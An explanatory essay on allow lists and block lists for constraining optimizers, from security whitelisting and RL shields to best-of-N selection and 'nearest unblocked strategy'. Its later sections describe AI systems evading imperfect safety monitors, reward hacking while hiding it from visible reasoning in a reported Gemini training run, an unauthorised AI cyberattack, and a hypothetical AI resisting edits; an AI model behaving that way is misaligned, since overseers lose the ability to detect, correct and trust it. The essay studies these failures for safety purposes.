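# Allow lists and block lists for constraining what an optimizer can choose

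## What the two kinds of list do to a search

An optimizer is a process that searches a set of candidates and returns one that scores high on some objective. The candidates can be plans, designs, actions or whole computer programs. A route planner, for example, compares ways of driving across town and returns a fast one. The procedure that trains a neural network is also an optimizer, because it searches possible settings of the network's internal numbers for ones that give few errors. People usually care about more than the score, so they often want to limit what the search can return. Two simple ways to do this are an allow list, which admits only candidates that somebody has judged safe, and a block list, which admits everything except candidates that somebody has judged unsafe. Older texts call them a whitelist and a blacklist, and some newer ones call the block list a denylist.

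*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies, using an objective that the system itself represents. Many things do a job well without being optimizers. A bottle cap, for example, holds water in but does not search. The optimizer in this case is the person who went through possible lids and picked this one.

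A thermostat could predict the room's temperature an hour from now under each of its settings, then pick the setting that comes closest to 20 degrees. The settings are its candidates, and closeness to 20 degrees is its objective. Its domain, the set of candidates the search can consider, has three members: boiler off, boiler low and boiler high. A small fire would also warm the room, and nothing in the objective counts against fires. The thermostat would still never light one, because the search only scores settings and no setting stands for a fire.

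A post on the forum LessWrong, *when can optimization be done safely*, splits optimization problems in much the same way, into a process, a metric (the objective) and a domain. It argues that people can trust the result when they understand all three well enough. Its example of a safe search is fitting a straight line to data. The domain contains only lines, and no line is dangerous, so a statistician can run the search as hard as she likes. Its example of an unsafe one is paying people for dead cobras. Some people bring in wild cobras they killed, but others start breeding cobras. The government wanted fewer cobras, but the objective was dead cobras, and the domain included breeding, which supplies dead cobras without reducing the number of live ones.

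The size of the domain is separate from the strength of the search. *Domain-limited optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, describes systems that optimize arbitrarily hard along a few dimensions of the world and leave the others alone. Dovetail hypothesizes that people could build very powerful optimizers safely in this way, but it writes about such systems as something nobody yet knows how to build.

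### Known safe, known unsafe and unlisted

Now give the job of warming the room to a household robot. It can do far more than turn a dial, so its designers have to think about what else it might do. They will judge some candidates safe and some unsafe, and they will never think about most of them. Call a candidate that nobody has judged either way *unlisted*. Here are five candidates, with invented scores for quick and cheap warmth:

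| Candidate | The designers' judgment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the boiler to low | safe | 60 |
| Turn the boiler to high | safe | 70 |
| Open the curtains on the sunny side | none | 75 |
| Leave the gas oven on with its door open | none | 90 |
| Light a fire on the carpet | unsafe | 95 |

With no list, the search returns the fire. With an allow list, it returns the boiler on high. With a block list, it returns the oven, which can fill the room with carbon monoxide.

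Write $S$ for the known safe candidates, $U$ for the known unsafe ones, $N$ for the unlisted ones and $f$ for the objective. The allow list gives the best candidate in $S$:

$$x_{\text{allow}} = \arg\max_{x \in S} f(x)$$

The block list gives the best candidate in $S$ and $N$ together:

$$x_{\text{block}} = \arg\max_{x \in S \cup N} f(x)$$

For a given set of judgments, the block list's winner never scores lower than the allow list's, because the block list permits every candidate in the allow list's set $S$ as well as those nobody has judged. If the two winners differ and there are no ties, the block list's winner is one of these unjudged candidates. If it were in $S$, it would be the best candidate in $S$, and the allow list would have returned it too.

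Computer security uses the same division. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), the US standards institute's advice on controlling which programs may run on a computer, distinguishes programs an organisation has authorised, programs it has tied to malicious activity, and a "graylist" of programs not yet classified as either. Antivirus software traditionally works as a block list. The products in the guide can run in several enforcement modes, which differ only in whether they refuse a program on neither list, run it, or ask the user.

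Asking a person is a third option, but it suits some searches better than others. It is practical when an office worker occasionally starts a new program. An optimizer may compare millions of candidates in an afternoon, too many for a person to rule on each, though a person can still review the final choice.

A candidate can also be on both lists, for example when two teams write them separately. *Access Control Policies and Languages in Open Environments* treats this as a separate problem. A system that accepts both permissions and denials needs a default for cases that no rule covers, since a complete set of rules would be very impractical, and a way to resolve cases where rules conflict. Below, a candidate on both lists counts as "unsafe".

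### Lists that are really rules

Some lists name each item individually. For example, an organisation can list each approved program by its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. This is precise but laborious, because an updated program stays blocked until somebody adds its new hash.

A list can instead be defined by a rule. Sedgewick and colleagues discuss allowing everything in a certain folder, which is weak unless the organisation tightly controls who can put files there. They also discuss allowing everything from a trusted publisher, which needs far less upkeep but lets in old versions with known security holes. A rule applies a judgment to items that nobody has looked at. This saves work, but it can also put an unsafe item on an allow list without anybody having called it safe. The rule can also be a classifier trained on examples, which has its own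 problems.

When a list is a rule that accepts or rejects every candidate, blocking a set is logically the same as allowing everything outside it. The two kinds of list still differ in how they treat a candidate the rule can't classify, which an allow list rejects and a block list accepts. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. In these methods, a safety function $\varphi(s, a)$ evaluates each action $a$ the agent might take in a situation $s$. The function returns 1 if it can verify that the action is safe, and 0 otherwise. Because it returns 0 for actions that are merely hard to analyse as well as for dangerous ones, it is an allow list, even though nobody wrote out the allowed actions.

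To verify an action, the function usually has to check more than the action's immediate result. It overestimates the set of states the action could lead to, then checks that each one is safe and leaves some safe action available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. A rule that only forbids driving over the edge would take effect too late to stop the car.

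A rule can also admit actions based on how risky they are. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) define the risk of an action in a given situation as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after taking it, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. The rule admits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. Their sample code sets $\delta$ to 0.05 over 15 steps, so a "safe" action can still have up to a 5% chance of leading to an unsafe state in that time. That may be acceptable for a toy robot in a grid, but plainly not for an airliner.

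### Before, during or after the search

Designers can apply the same list before, during or after a search. They can restrict the domain before the search starts, as with the thermostat, so that the search covers only permitted candidates. During the search, they can discard each candidate that fails the check before comparing it with the others. Or they can run the search without the list and check only the winner against it.

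Filtering a complete search gives the same answer as shrinking the domain beforehand. Checking only the winner may not, because the winner can fail the check, and the designers then have to decide what happens next. Suppose the household robot searches every option and then checks the winner against an allow list. The winner is the fire, which is rejected. If the robot then tries its next-best option each time one is rejected, it rejects the oven and the curtains too and settles on the boiler on high, as before. If it does nothing after the first rejection, the room stays cold.

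Reinforcement learning has versions of both arrangements. Alshiekh and colleagues built a "shield", which they compute in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a rough model of the environment. The shield can act before the agent chooses, giving it a list of safe actions at every step, or afterward, checking the chosen action and correcting it only if it is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues divide the later interventions into replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, and projection, which moves it to the nearest safe one. They compared these with masking, which restricts the choice beforehand, on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small quadrotor. All the methods kept the agent safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

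So acting early doesn't automatically improve performance. The case for it rests on a different worry. *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article from the former AI alignment website Arbital, argues strongly that nobody should run a search for ways to hurt them, and that ensuring such a search finds nothing is only a second line of defence. Its example is a limited AI that suddenly gets an Internet connection and does nothing with it, because its programmers have not yet approved that domain for it to think about. The pendulum experiments provide little evidence about this worry, because their agents were small and their safety function was right about every action it admitted. Relying on a check of the winner is more worrying when the check can be wrong, since it has to judge the candidate that a strong search has ranked highest.

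Lists that act early can also run into trouble, because sometimes no action passes. Pranger and Könighofer call such a situation dangerous, and their shield then allows the actions with the least risk, even though they all exceed the threshold. This is sensible for a robot that has to do something, but it means the list stops being a strict allow list when the danger is greatest. To keep it strict, a designer needs an action that is always safe, such as braking or standing still, and in some situations no such action exists.

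### Misses and needless exclusions

Any list can go wrong in two ways. It can admit an unsafe candidate (a *miss*) or reject a safe one (a *needless exclusion*). For the household robot, the block list misses the oven and the allow list needlessly excludes the curtains. Sedgewick and colleagues call these errors false negatives and false positives, the usual terms in their field, and explain that in an organisation the first lead to more malware infections and the second leave staff unable to run software they need.

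If both lists rest on the same judgments, the allow list never has more misses than the block list and never has fewer needless exclusions. The allow list misses only the unsafe candidates that somebody wrongly put in $S$, while the block list misses those and every unsafe candidate in $N$. The block list needlessly excludes only the safe candidates that somebody wrongly put in $U$, while the allow list excludes those and every safe candidate in $N$.

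This theorem about sets doesn't account for how good the judgments are. In practice nobody makes the same judgments for both kinds of list. A team that has to approve every item may get tired and approve whole folders, filling $S$ with items that don't belong there.

The safety function that Krasowski and colleagues describe may reject safe actions, but it never admits an unsafe one, so the actions it verifies are a subset of the safe actions. This guarantee requires a conservative model of the system that covers everything relevant to safety. If the real system can do something the model leaves out, the guarantee no longer holds, and where no such model exists, these methods don't apply.

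### The claim that allow lists are safer

The LessWrong series that opened with the lines and the cobras advises that an allow list of known-safe candidates is safer than a block list of known-unsafe ones. It adds that the limits can be extremely strict at first and that designers can carefully loosen them later, often before the search even starts. The series offers this as a guideline, without a proof or an experiment. The comparison of misses above supports the preference for allow lists, so long as the judgments behind both lists are equally good. The advice to start strict and loosen later needs a separate argument.

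The idea is much older than its use for optimizers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called it the principle of fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They reasoned that in any large system people will fail to think properly about some of the objects, so refusal is the safer default (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). They added that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to result in somebody being refused, which that person soon notices, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

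*Default Authorisation*, a set of teaching notes from Imperial College London, recommends refusing by default on networked systems but accepts a permissive default in closed, trusted settings such as home computers. Sedgewick and colleagues also think allow lists are generally unworkable on home computers, but their reason is that nobody is there to maintain them.

The point about which mistakes people notice applies only in part to optimizers. When a computer wrongly refuses to open a file, the person who wanted it will complain. But if an allow list wrongly excludes a good candidate from a search, nobody was waiting for that candidate, and the search returns the best of what remains, which looks reasonable. The household robot, for example, goes on turning up the boiler on sunny days. Designers who plan to start strict and loosen later will have to look for needless exclusions themselves,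 because people will complain about few of them.

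## How searching for the best candidate magnifies errors in a list

Counting a block list's misses can understate how often a search will return something unsafe, because the search picks the highest scorer, and unsafe candidates can be much more common among high scorers than among all the candidates the list admits. If a list admits one unsafe candidate for every 10,000 safe ones, a random pick would be unsafe about once in 10,000 runs, but the highest scorer could be unsafe much more often.

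### A worked example

In a hypothetical search of a million candidates, 990,000 are safe, and their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10,000 are unsafe. Their scores have the same standard deviation but average 2, perhaps because cutting corners on safety makes a high score easier to reach. With no list, the highest-scoring candidate is unsafe about 99% of the time.

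Adding a block list that catches 99% of the unsafe candidates and never rejects a safe one leaves 100 unsafe candidates among the 990,100 that remain, or about 1 in 10,000. The winner is still unsafe about 22% of the time.

The exact calculation adds up, over every possible score $x$, the chance that one of the 100 unsafe candidates scores $x$ while the other 99 and all the safe ones score less:

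$$P(\text{unsafe winner}) = \int 100\,\varphi(x-2)\,\Phi(x-2)^{99}\,\Phi(x)^{990{,}000}\,dx \approx 0.22$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given score and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below that score. A shortcut shows why the answer is so large. If the winner scores $x$, the odds that it is unsafe are very nearly the ratio of unsafe to safe candidates at that score:

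$$\text{odds} \approx \frac{100}{990{,}000}\cdot\frac{\varphi(x-2)}{\varphi(x)} = \frac{e^{2x-2}}{9{,}900}$$

At a score of 0, where candidates are most common, the list permits about one unsafe candidate for every 73,000 safe ones. The best of the 990,000 safe candidates scores 4.86 on average, and at that score the ratio is about 1 to 4. Above 5.6, a winner is more likely to be unsafe than safe. The list's error rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over all the candidates it permits, most of which the search would never return.

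The risk also grows as the optimizer searches more candidates, even if the list gets no worse. With the same proportions and 100 million candidates, the winner is unsafe about 65% of the time. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) prove what happens in the limit for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and the system returns the one that a second model, the reward model, scores highest. They compare the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, then as N grows without bound, the returned answer comes from the group with the higher average score, however small that group's share of the answers.

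The bad group doesn't even need a higher average. If its scores are more spread out, it wins in the limit anyway, and Yano and colleagues estimate the search size at which it catches up as

$$n^{\star} = e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$$

where $d$ is the correct answers' lead in average score and $s$ is the amount by which the wrong answers' standard deviation exceeds that of the correct ones. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a spread of 1 against 1.25. The formula then gives about 3,000 candidates. This is only a first approximation, and it leaves out how rare the wrong answers are. But the pattern seems to be common. When Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, correct answers had higher average scores while incorrect ones often had the larger spread.

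Searching magnifies errors only if the highest-scoring candidates are more likely to be unsafe than the rest. If safe and unsafe candidates had identical score distributions, the winner would be unsafe 1 time in 10,000 no matter how many candidates were searched. If unsafe candidates tended to score lower and their scores were no more spread out, searching more candidates would make the winner safer.

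### Why an ordinary test can miss the problem

A designer might check a list on a random sample of candidates and find almost no errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* why this is weak evidence about the candidate a search will select. The result of a best-of-N search depends mostly on the quality of the candidates with the top $1/N$ of scores. With 64 candidates, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1%. A fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 hardly affects a search of 64 candidates, but it can determine the winner in a search of a million.

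Gui and colleagues' measurements are less alarming than the theory. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question, and examined the answers scoring in the top eighth. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, those answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing short programs. With one reward model, picking the best of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 17 percentage points. Ordinary ranking accuracy, averaged over all the answers, predicted which combinations would go wrong about as well as a measure that used only the top answers. Average measures therefore give some information about the winner, at least in searches this small. Gui and colleagues add that results from a pool of answers can't guarantee anything about searches larger than the pool.

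Drug discovery already runs much larger searches. In virtual screening, a docking program estimates how well each molecule in a library would fit a target protein, and chemists then make and test some of the top scorers. The review *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* points out that a false positive rate of one in a million, applied to ten billion molecules, gives 10,000 false hits, which is enough to fill any shortlist. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that both simulations and real screens suggest that as libraries grow, more of the very top ranks go to molecules that "cheat the scoring function". A false hit wastes a chemist's time and isn't usually dangerous, but the same arithmetic applies to errors in a list.

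### Two benefits that are easy to confuse

If the optimizer searches only a random 10,000 of the million candidates, about 100 of them are unsafe, and a check with the same 1% miss rate lets about one through. The share of unsafe candidates among those that pass is still about 1 in 10,000, but the risk of an unsafe winner falls from 22% to about 4%. The expected best safe score also falls, from 4.86 to 3.85.

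People who favour allow lists might put this improvement down to careful approval. But nobody approved anything more carefully here. The whole gain comes from the smaller domain, and it works by weakening the search. In this example the odds of an unsafe winner depend only on its score, so the designers could get much the same result by searching all million candidates and returning the best one that scores below 4. That also carries a risk of about 4%. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, also limit how hard the search selects.)

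Rejecting unlisted candidates is a separate benefit of an allow list. Suppose the block list's 100 misses are all candidates that nobody had thought about. An allow list would reject all of them, along with the safe candidates nobody had thought about. If it covers half the safe candidates (495,000) and wrongly includes one unsafe candidate, the risk is about 0.4% and the expected best safe score is 4.72.

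| What the search covers | Unsafe candidates admitted | Chance of an unsafe winner | Expected best safe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million, no list | 10,000 | 99% | 4.86 |
| A million, block list missing 1% | 100 | 22% | 4.86 |
| A random 10,000, check missing 1% | 1 | 4% | 3.85 |
| A random 10,000, check missing 10% | 10 | 31% | 3.85 |
| Allow list with half the safe candidates and one mistake | 1 | 0.4% | 4.72 |

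The random 10,000 and the large allow list each contain one unsafe candidate, but the risk is ten times higher with the random 10,000, because that candidate has to outscore only 9,900 safe ones instead of 495,000. Needlessly excluding safe candidates can therefore reduce safety as well as usefulness, since a missed unsafe candidate then has less competition. If the allow list had covered all the safe candidates and still included one unsafe candidate, the risk would have been about 0.3%.

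Few teams could approve half a million candidates with only one error. Careful approval is slow, which tends to keep carefully checked lists short, so a careful check and a small domain often occur together. It still matters which one a team relies on, because if its safety comes from a small domain, enlarging the domain will remove that safety, even if the check stays as good as before.

### What a smaller domain costs

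The price depends on how quickly high scores become rare. For a normal distribution, the share of candidates scoring above a high $x$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. A search of $n$ candidates therefore has about $n e^{-x^2/2}$ of them above $x$, and the best score should lie near the point where that number falls to one:

$$n e^{-x^2/2} \approx 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx \sqrt{2\ln n}$$

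For a million candidates this gives 5.26, somewhat above the true average of 4.86. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a comparison of ways to compute this average, treats the square root as an upper bound that is inaccurate for small samples but shows the diminishing returns clearly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer formula, $(0.2069\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$. The result is 4.87 for a million candidates and 3.86 for 10,000, within about 0.01 of the figures in the worked example.

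Thin tails like these make restriction cheap. Throwing away 99% of the candidates at random costs about a fifth of the best score.

Power-law tails are different. Suppose the share of candidates scoring above $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$ for scores from 1 upward, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more extreme scores. The same reasoning gives

$$n x^{-\alpha} \approx 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx n^{1/\alpha}$$

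When $\alpha$ is above 1, the best score has a finite average, which *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) derives exactly. For large $n$ it is close to $\Gamma(1-1/\alpha)\,n^{1/\alpha}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\Gamma(1-1/\alpha)$ is a constant factor. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the same growth rate but writes it as $n^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, because its $\alpha$ is larger by one. With our $\alpha = 2$, the best of a million candidates scores about 1,770 on average and the best of 10,000 about 177, so discarding 99% of the candidates lowers the average best score by about 90%.

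Making the search smaller may also not make it safer. Suppose the unsafe candidates follow the same power law as the safe ones, but with every score doubled. An unsafe candidate is then four times as likely as a safe one to reach any given high score. If the list leaves 1 unsafe candidate in 10,000, the winner of a large search is unsafe about 4 times in 10,000. The risk is nearly the same for a search a hundredth of the size, as long as that search is still large. The risk again grows with the size of the search if the unsafe candidates have a heavier tail, meaning a smaller $\alpha$.

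However, a long tail of scores may come from errors rather than good candidates. Gui and colleagues analyse a score that equals a candidate's true value plus an independent error, where the true value has an upper limit. If the errors are normally distributed, a larger search never lowers the winner's expected true value. If they follow a power law, the winner of a very large search is on average no better than a random pick. In that case the $n^{1/\alpha}$ growth comes from the errors, and restricting the search sacrifices little or no true value.

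Chemists have directly tested what is lost by searching a smaller domain. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* compares a screen of 1.7 billion molecules with an earlier one of 99 million against the same bacterial enzyme. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and found more potent molecules. I am cautious about the factor of two because the earlier screen tested only 44 molecules, and hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a bigger domain mostly adds false hits.

 

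A domain can also shrink in a way that keeps most of the good candidates. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a search of 13.2 billion molecules for inhibitors of the same enzyme. The search docked only the 360 million molecules with a negative charge, since most known inhibitors have one. In the earlier screen of 1.7 billion, such molecules made up over 96% of the 727 in the top-scoring group, and most of the rest had scored well because of flaws in the scoring function. Cutting the domain by 97% probably lost few real inhibitors, whereas a random cut of the same size would have lost about 97% of them.

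### The optimizer's curse

Selection distorts scores even when every candidate is safe. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value was overestimated.

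If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 30 options it is 2.04, and with a million it is 4.86, which is the calculation in the worked example. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. With three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

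Auctions have the same problem, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats this "winner's curse" and the optimizer's curse as one mechanism that strengthens with the number of competitors. It cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8, where the average winning bid was $10.01, and experiments in which groups of three or four bidders made some profit while groups of six or seven lost money.

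The optimizer's curse alone is a poor argument for a small domain. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of a million estimates is 6.88, and the option behind it is worth 3.44. The best of 10,000 averages 5.45, and its option is worth 2.72. The larger search overestimates its winner by more but still finds a better option. When a list fails to exclude an unsafe option, the error is more serious because choosing that option may do harm, rather than just bring less value than estimated.

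Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with what was known beforehand, which pulls extreme estimates toward typical values. In the case just described, the correction halves every estimate. This removes the expected disappointment but doesn't change the order, so the same candidate wins. The correction can change the winner when some estimates are noisier than others.

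Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that the calculation this remedy requires is often too hard to carry out, and that its result is trustworthy only if the prior assumptions fit the world. They also describe a worse failure, "extremal Goodhart", in which a strong search reaches candidates so unusual that the old relation between score and value no longer holds. Surrogate models, which predict scores in place of real tests, can fail this way on candidates outside the data they learned from.

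Correcting for a list's errors involves the same difficulties. In the worked example, designers could use the odds formula to distrust very high scores, but only if they knew how many unsafe candidates the list had missed and how those candidates score. People rarely know this about candidates they have never considered.

### When an allow list has no advantage

A list affects a search only through which candidates it admits. If an allow list admits the same 990,000 safe candidates and 100 unsafe ones as the block list, the winner is also unsafe 22% of the time. An allow list can become this broad when a team approves whole categories at once, or when an automatic rule approves everything that resembles past successes. It then excludes few candidates, even though it refuses unlisted ones by default.

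A shorter list can be worse if the vetting is poor enough. With 10,000 random candidates and a check that misses 10% of the unsafe ones, the winner is unsafe about 31% of the time. That is a higher risk than with the block list, and the winner also scores lower.

How a team shortens the list also matters. Vetting takes effort, so a team might score all million candidates first and vet only the 10,000 highest scorers. If the vetting misses the same 1% of unsafe candidates, the risk is 22% again. The best admitted candidate in the shortlist is also the best admitted candidate in the full million, so the reduced vetting doesn't weaken the search.

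## Why block lists fail when the search is strong

If designers ban the best option, the search tends to settle on the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, called this problem "nearest unblocked strategy". When the new option is also harmful, designers can add it to the block list and search again, but Yudkowsky argued that with a strong search they may have to keep doing this forever.

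### Banning one drug at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains the problem with a story about an AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power. The AI now understands more of the world and can consider more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice this plan before the AI carries it out, and they deduct 100 points from the score of any event in which the AI gives people heroin. Then the AI gets slightly smarter. The whole sequence runs like this:

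| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Cocaine, marijuana and the other drugs on the government's schedule |
| Invent a new happiness drug | The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Any machine forcibly giving people heroin |
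| Pay humans to give people heroin | Anybody giving people happiness drugs against their will, with an exception for the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of their own opiates | Nothing, because the AI is now too capable for the programmers to edit against its will |

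After the sixth ban the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well until it thinks of altering brains.

Write $U_i$ for the objective in round $i$ and $X_i$ for the option that scores best under it. The programmers dislike $X_i$, so they write a penalty $P_i$ that covers it, and the new objective is

$$U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$$

The search now returns something acceptable. Then the domain grows, and the best option under $U_{i+1}$ is a new one, $X_{i+1}$, which differs from $X_i$ just enough to escape $P_i$.

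After each patch, the AI behaves well until it can reach the next bad option, so a developer who tests it in the meantime will find nothing wrong. Arbital therefore raises a concern about short-term incentives in AI development, which reward people for getting today's system to work without visible problems.

The penalty could also be too small. If drugging a city with heroin gained 1,000 points of happiness and the penalty were 100, the AI could do it and still come out ahead. A hard limit on heroin would prevent that, since no score can outweigh it, but the AI could still switch to cocaine, just as it could under a penalty.

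### Why the next winner resembles the last

Suppose the options lie along a line, and an option at position $x$ scores $100 - x^2$. The best one is at 0 and scores 100. If the designers ban everything within a distance $r$ of it, the search moves to the edge of the ban and scores

$$f(r) = 100 - r^2$$

Scores change slowly near the top of a smooth peak, so banning the top leaves options beside it that are almost as good. A ban reaching 1 unit in each direction lowers the best available score by only one point, and a ban reaching 2 units lowers it by four. If the best harmless option elsewhere scores 60, the ban has to reach about 6.3 units in each direction before the search leaves this peak. The designers have to ban every harmful option that scores above 60, and the search has never returned most of them.

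A ban is easy to specify on a line, where two numbers describe it. Real options differ in thousands of ways, so a ban can fail because of a gap in any direction. A strong search is good at finding these gaps, since a harmful option in a gap scores higher than the harmless ones. If a harmful peak elsewhere scores higher than the options at the edge of the ban, the search will jump to that peak instead.

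In a fixed, finite domain the repairs eventually end, because every round removes at least one unsafe candidate. The household robot from earlier needs only one more ban, on the gas oven, after which it opens the curtains. The happiness story is harder because its domain keeps growing and the programmers have to catch every bad plan before the AI carries it out. If they had an independent 95% chance of catching each plan in time, they would get through six rounds about 74% of the time and fifty rounds about 8% of the time.

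Arbital says the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, never deceived them and let them keep editing its objective, but it advises against relying on this.

### Where the argument applies

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the AI must choose options for their consequences, or search in some other way where whatever made one option attractive can also make a similar one attractive. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that the similar options are too complicated for anyone to be sure they have described them all. Third, the AI must lack an exact definition of what people value in that domain.

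Tic-tac-toe isn't a rich domain, so a block list with one entry is enough to keep a program out of the centre square. Designers can ban that square and check the other eight, none of which plays the same role in the game.

Chess is complex, but a chess program can have an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to specify which positions are good. Arbital contrasts this with an imaginary early program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the designers forbid that, the program may well move the queen to the left edge instead, because the flaw in its judgment remains.

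Human happiness meets all three preconditions. Part of the difficulty is that people use short words for complicated things. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes has a very irregular boundary. Similarly, "make people happy, but not in a weird, bad way" sounds simple, but Arbital argues that conveying what it means would take a great deal of effort, and that several patches or a set of labelled examples probably wouldn't be enough.

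This part of the argument looks weaker now that language models learn the ordinary meaning of such words from text. A current model can explain why drugging a city's residents is a bad way to make them happy. The remaining worry is that a system may understand a rule but still break it when doing so scores higher.

Computers are also a rich domain. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 real block lists of commands for AI agents and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete.

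### Would anyone build such a system?

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that the concern seemed basically sensible, but he read it as an argument against a whole approach to building AI. He thought any design with this problem was probably unworkable for many other reasons. He considered it unlikely that people would ever build a system that maximises something and rules out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that "looks totally doomed". In his view, if people can't explicitly define what they want, they have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He expected reasonable researchers to work on designs that succeed, or that fail for subtle reasons, and he suspected that Yudkowsky had less faith in those researchers.

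Yudkowsky had trouble finding a claim on which he and Christiano sharply disagreed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will pursue consequences or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought they would. He expected Christiano to disagree and to point to approval agents, which choose actions by how much a person would approve of them. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

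So both men thought that a growing list of bans can't make a strong maximiser safe. Christiano's reply is a good reason not to spend years improving such lists, but it is less reassuring as a prediction of what developers will do, because some have since combined rewards and penalties in much the way he described.

### Penalties in real training

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses scenarios similar to how developers now train AI agents. The agent gains reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. The optimizer is the training procedure, which reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so it can find ways around a penalty even if the agent never looks for them.

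The condition for trouble is simple. Let $g$ be the extra reward the agent can expect from breaking a rule, $p$ the chance that the monitor notices and $P$ the penalty. Breaking the rule pays whenever

$$pP < g$$

If the gain $g$ from a violation is 0.3 and the penalty $P$ is 1, violations increase expected reward as long as the monitor notices fewer than 30% of them. Tripling the penalty lowers that threshold to 10%. But training can reduce $p$, the fraction noticed, by reinforcing violations that are harder to notice, and a larger penalty does not deter violations that the monitor never notices.

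Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps, but the agent can then learn to evade that one too, and if the AI is dangerous enough, even one successful evasion might be unacceptable. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough either, because an agent that can distinguish it from task training can learn to follow the rules only during the behaviour training. Baum started from a cyberattack that an AI model carried out without authorisation in 2026, but the argument is an analysis of incentives.

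Google accidentally ran something close to an experiment on this. During a training run, a penalty for "reward hacks" was applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

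During training, hacking-related wording in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working.

If those signs rose in proportion to the hacks themselves, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80. The much larger fall in wording would then mean that the model wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

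This fits Yudkowsky's pattern closely. The penalty applied to taking a shortcut and writing about it, and the most similar unpenalized option was to take the shortcut without writing about it. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty is why the shortcut went unmentioned. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

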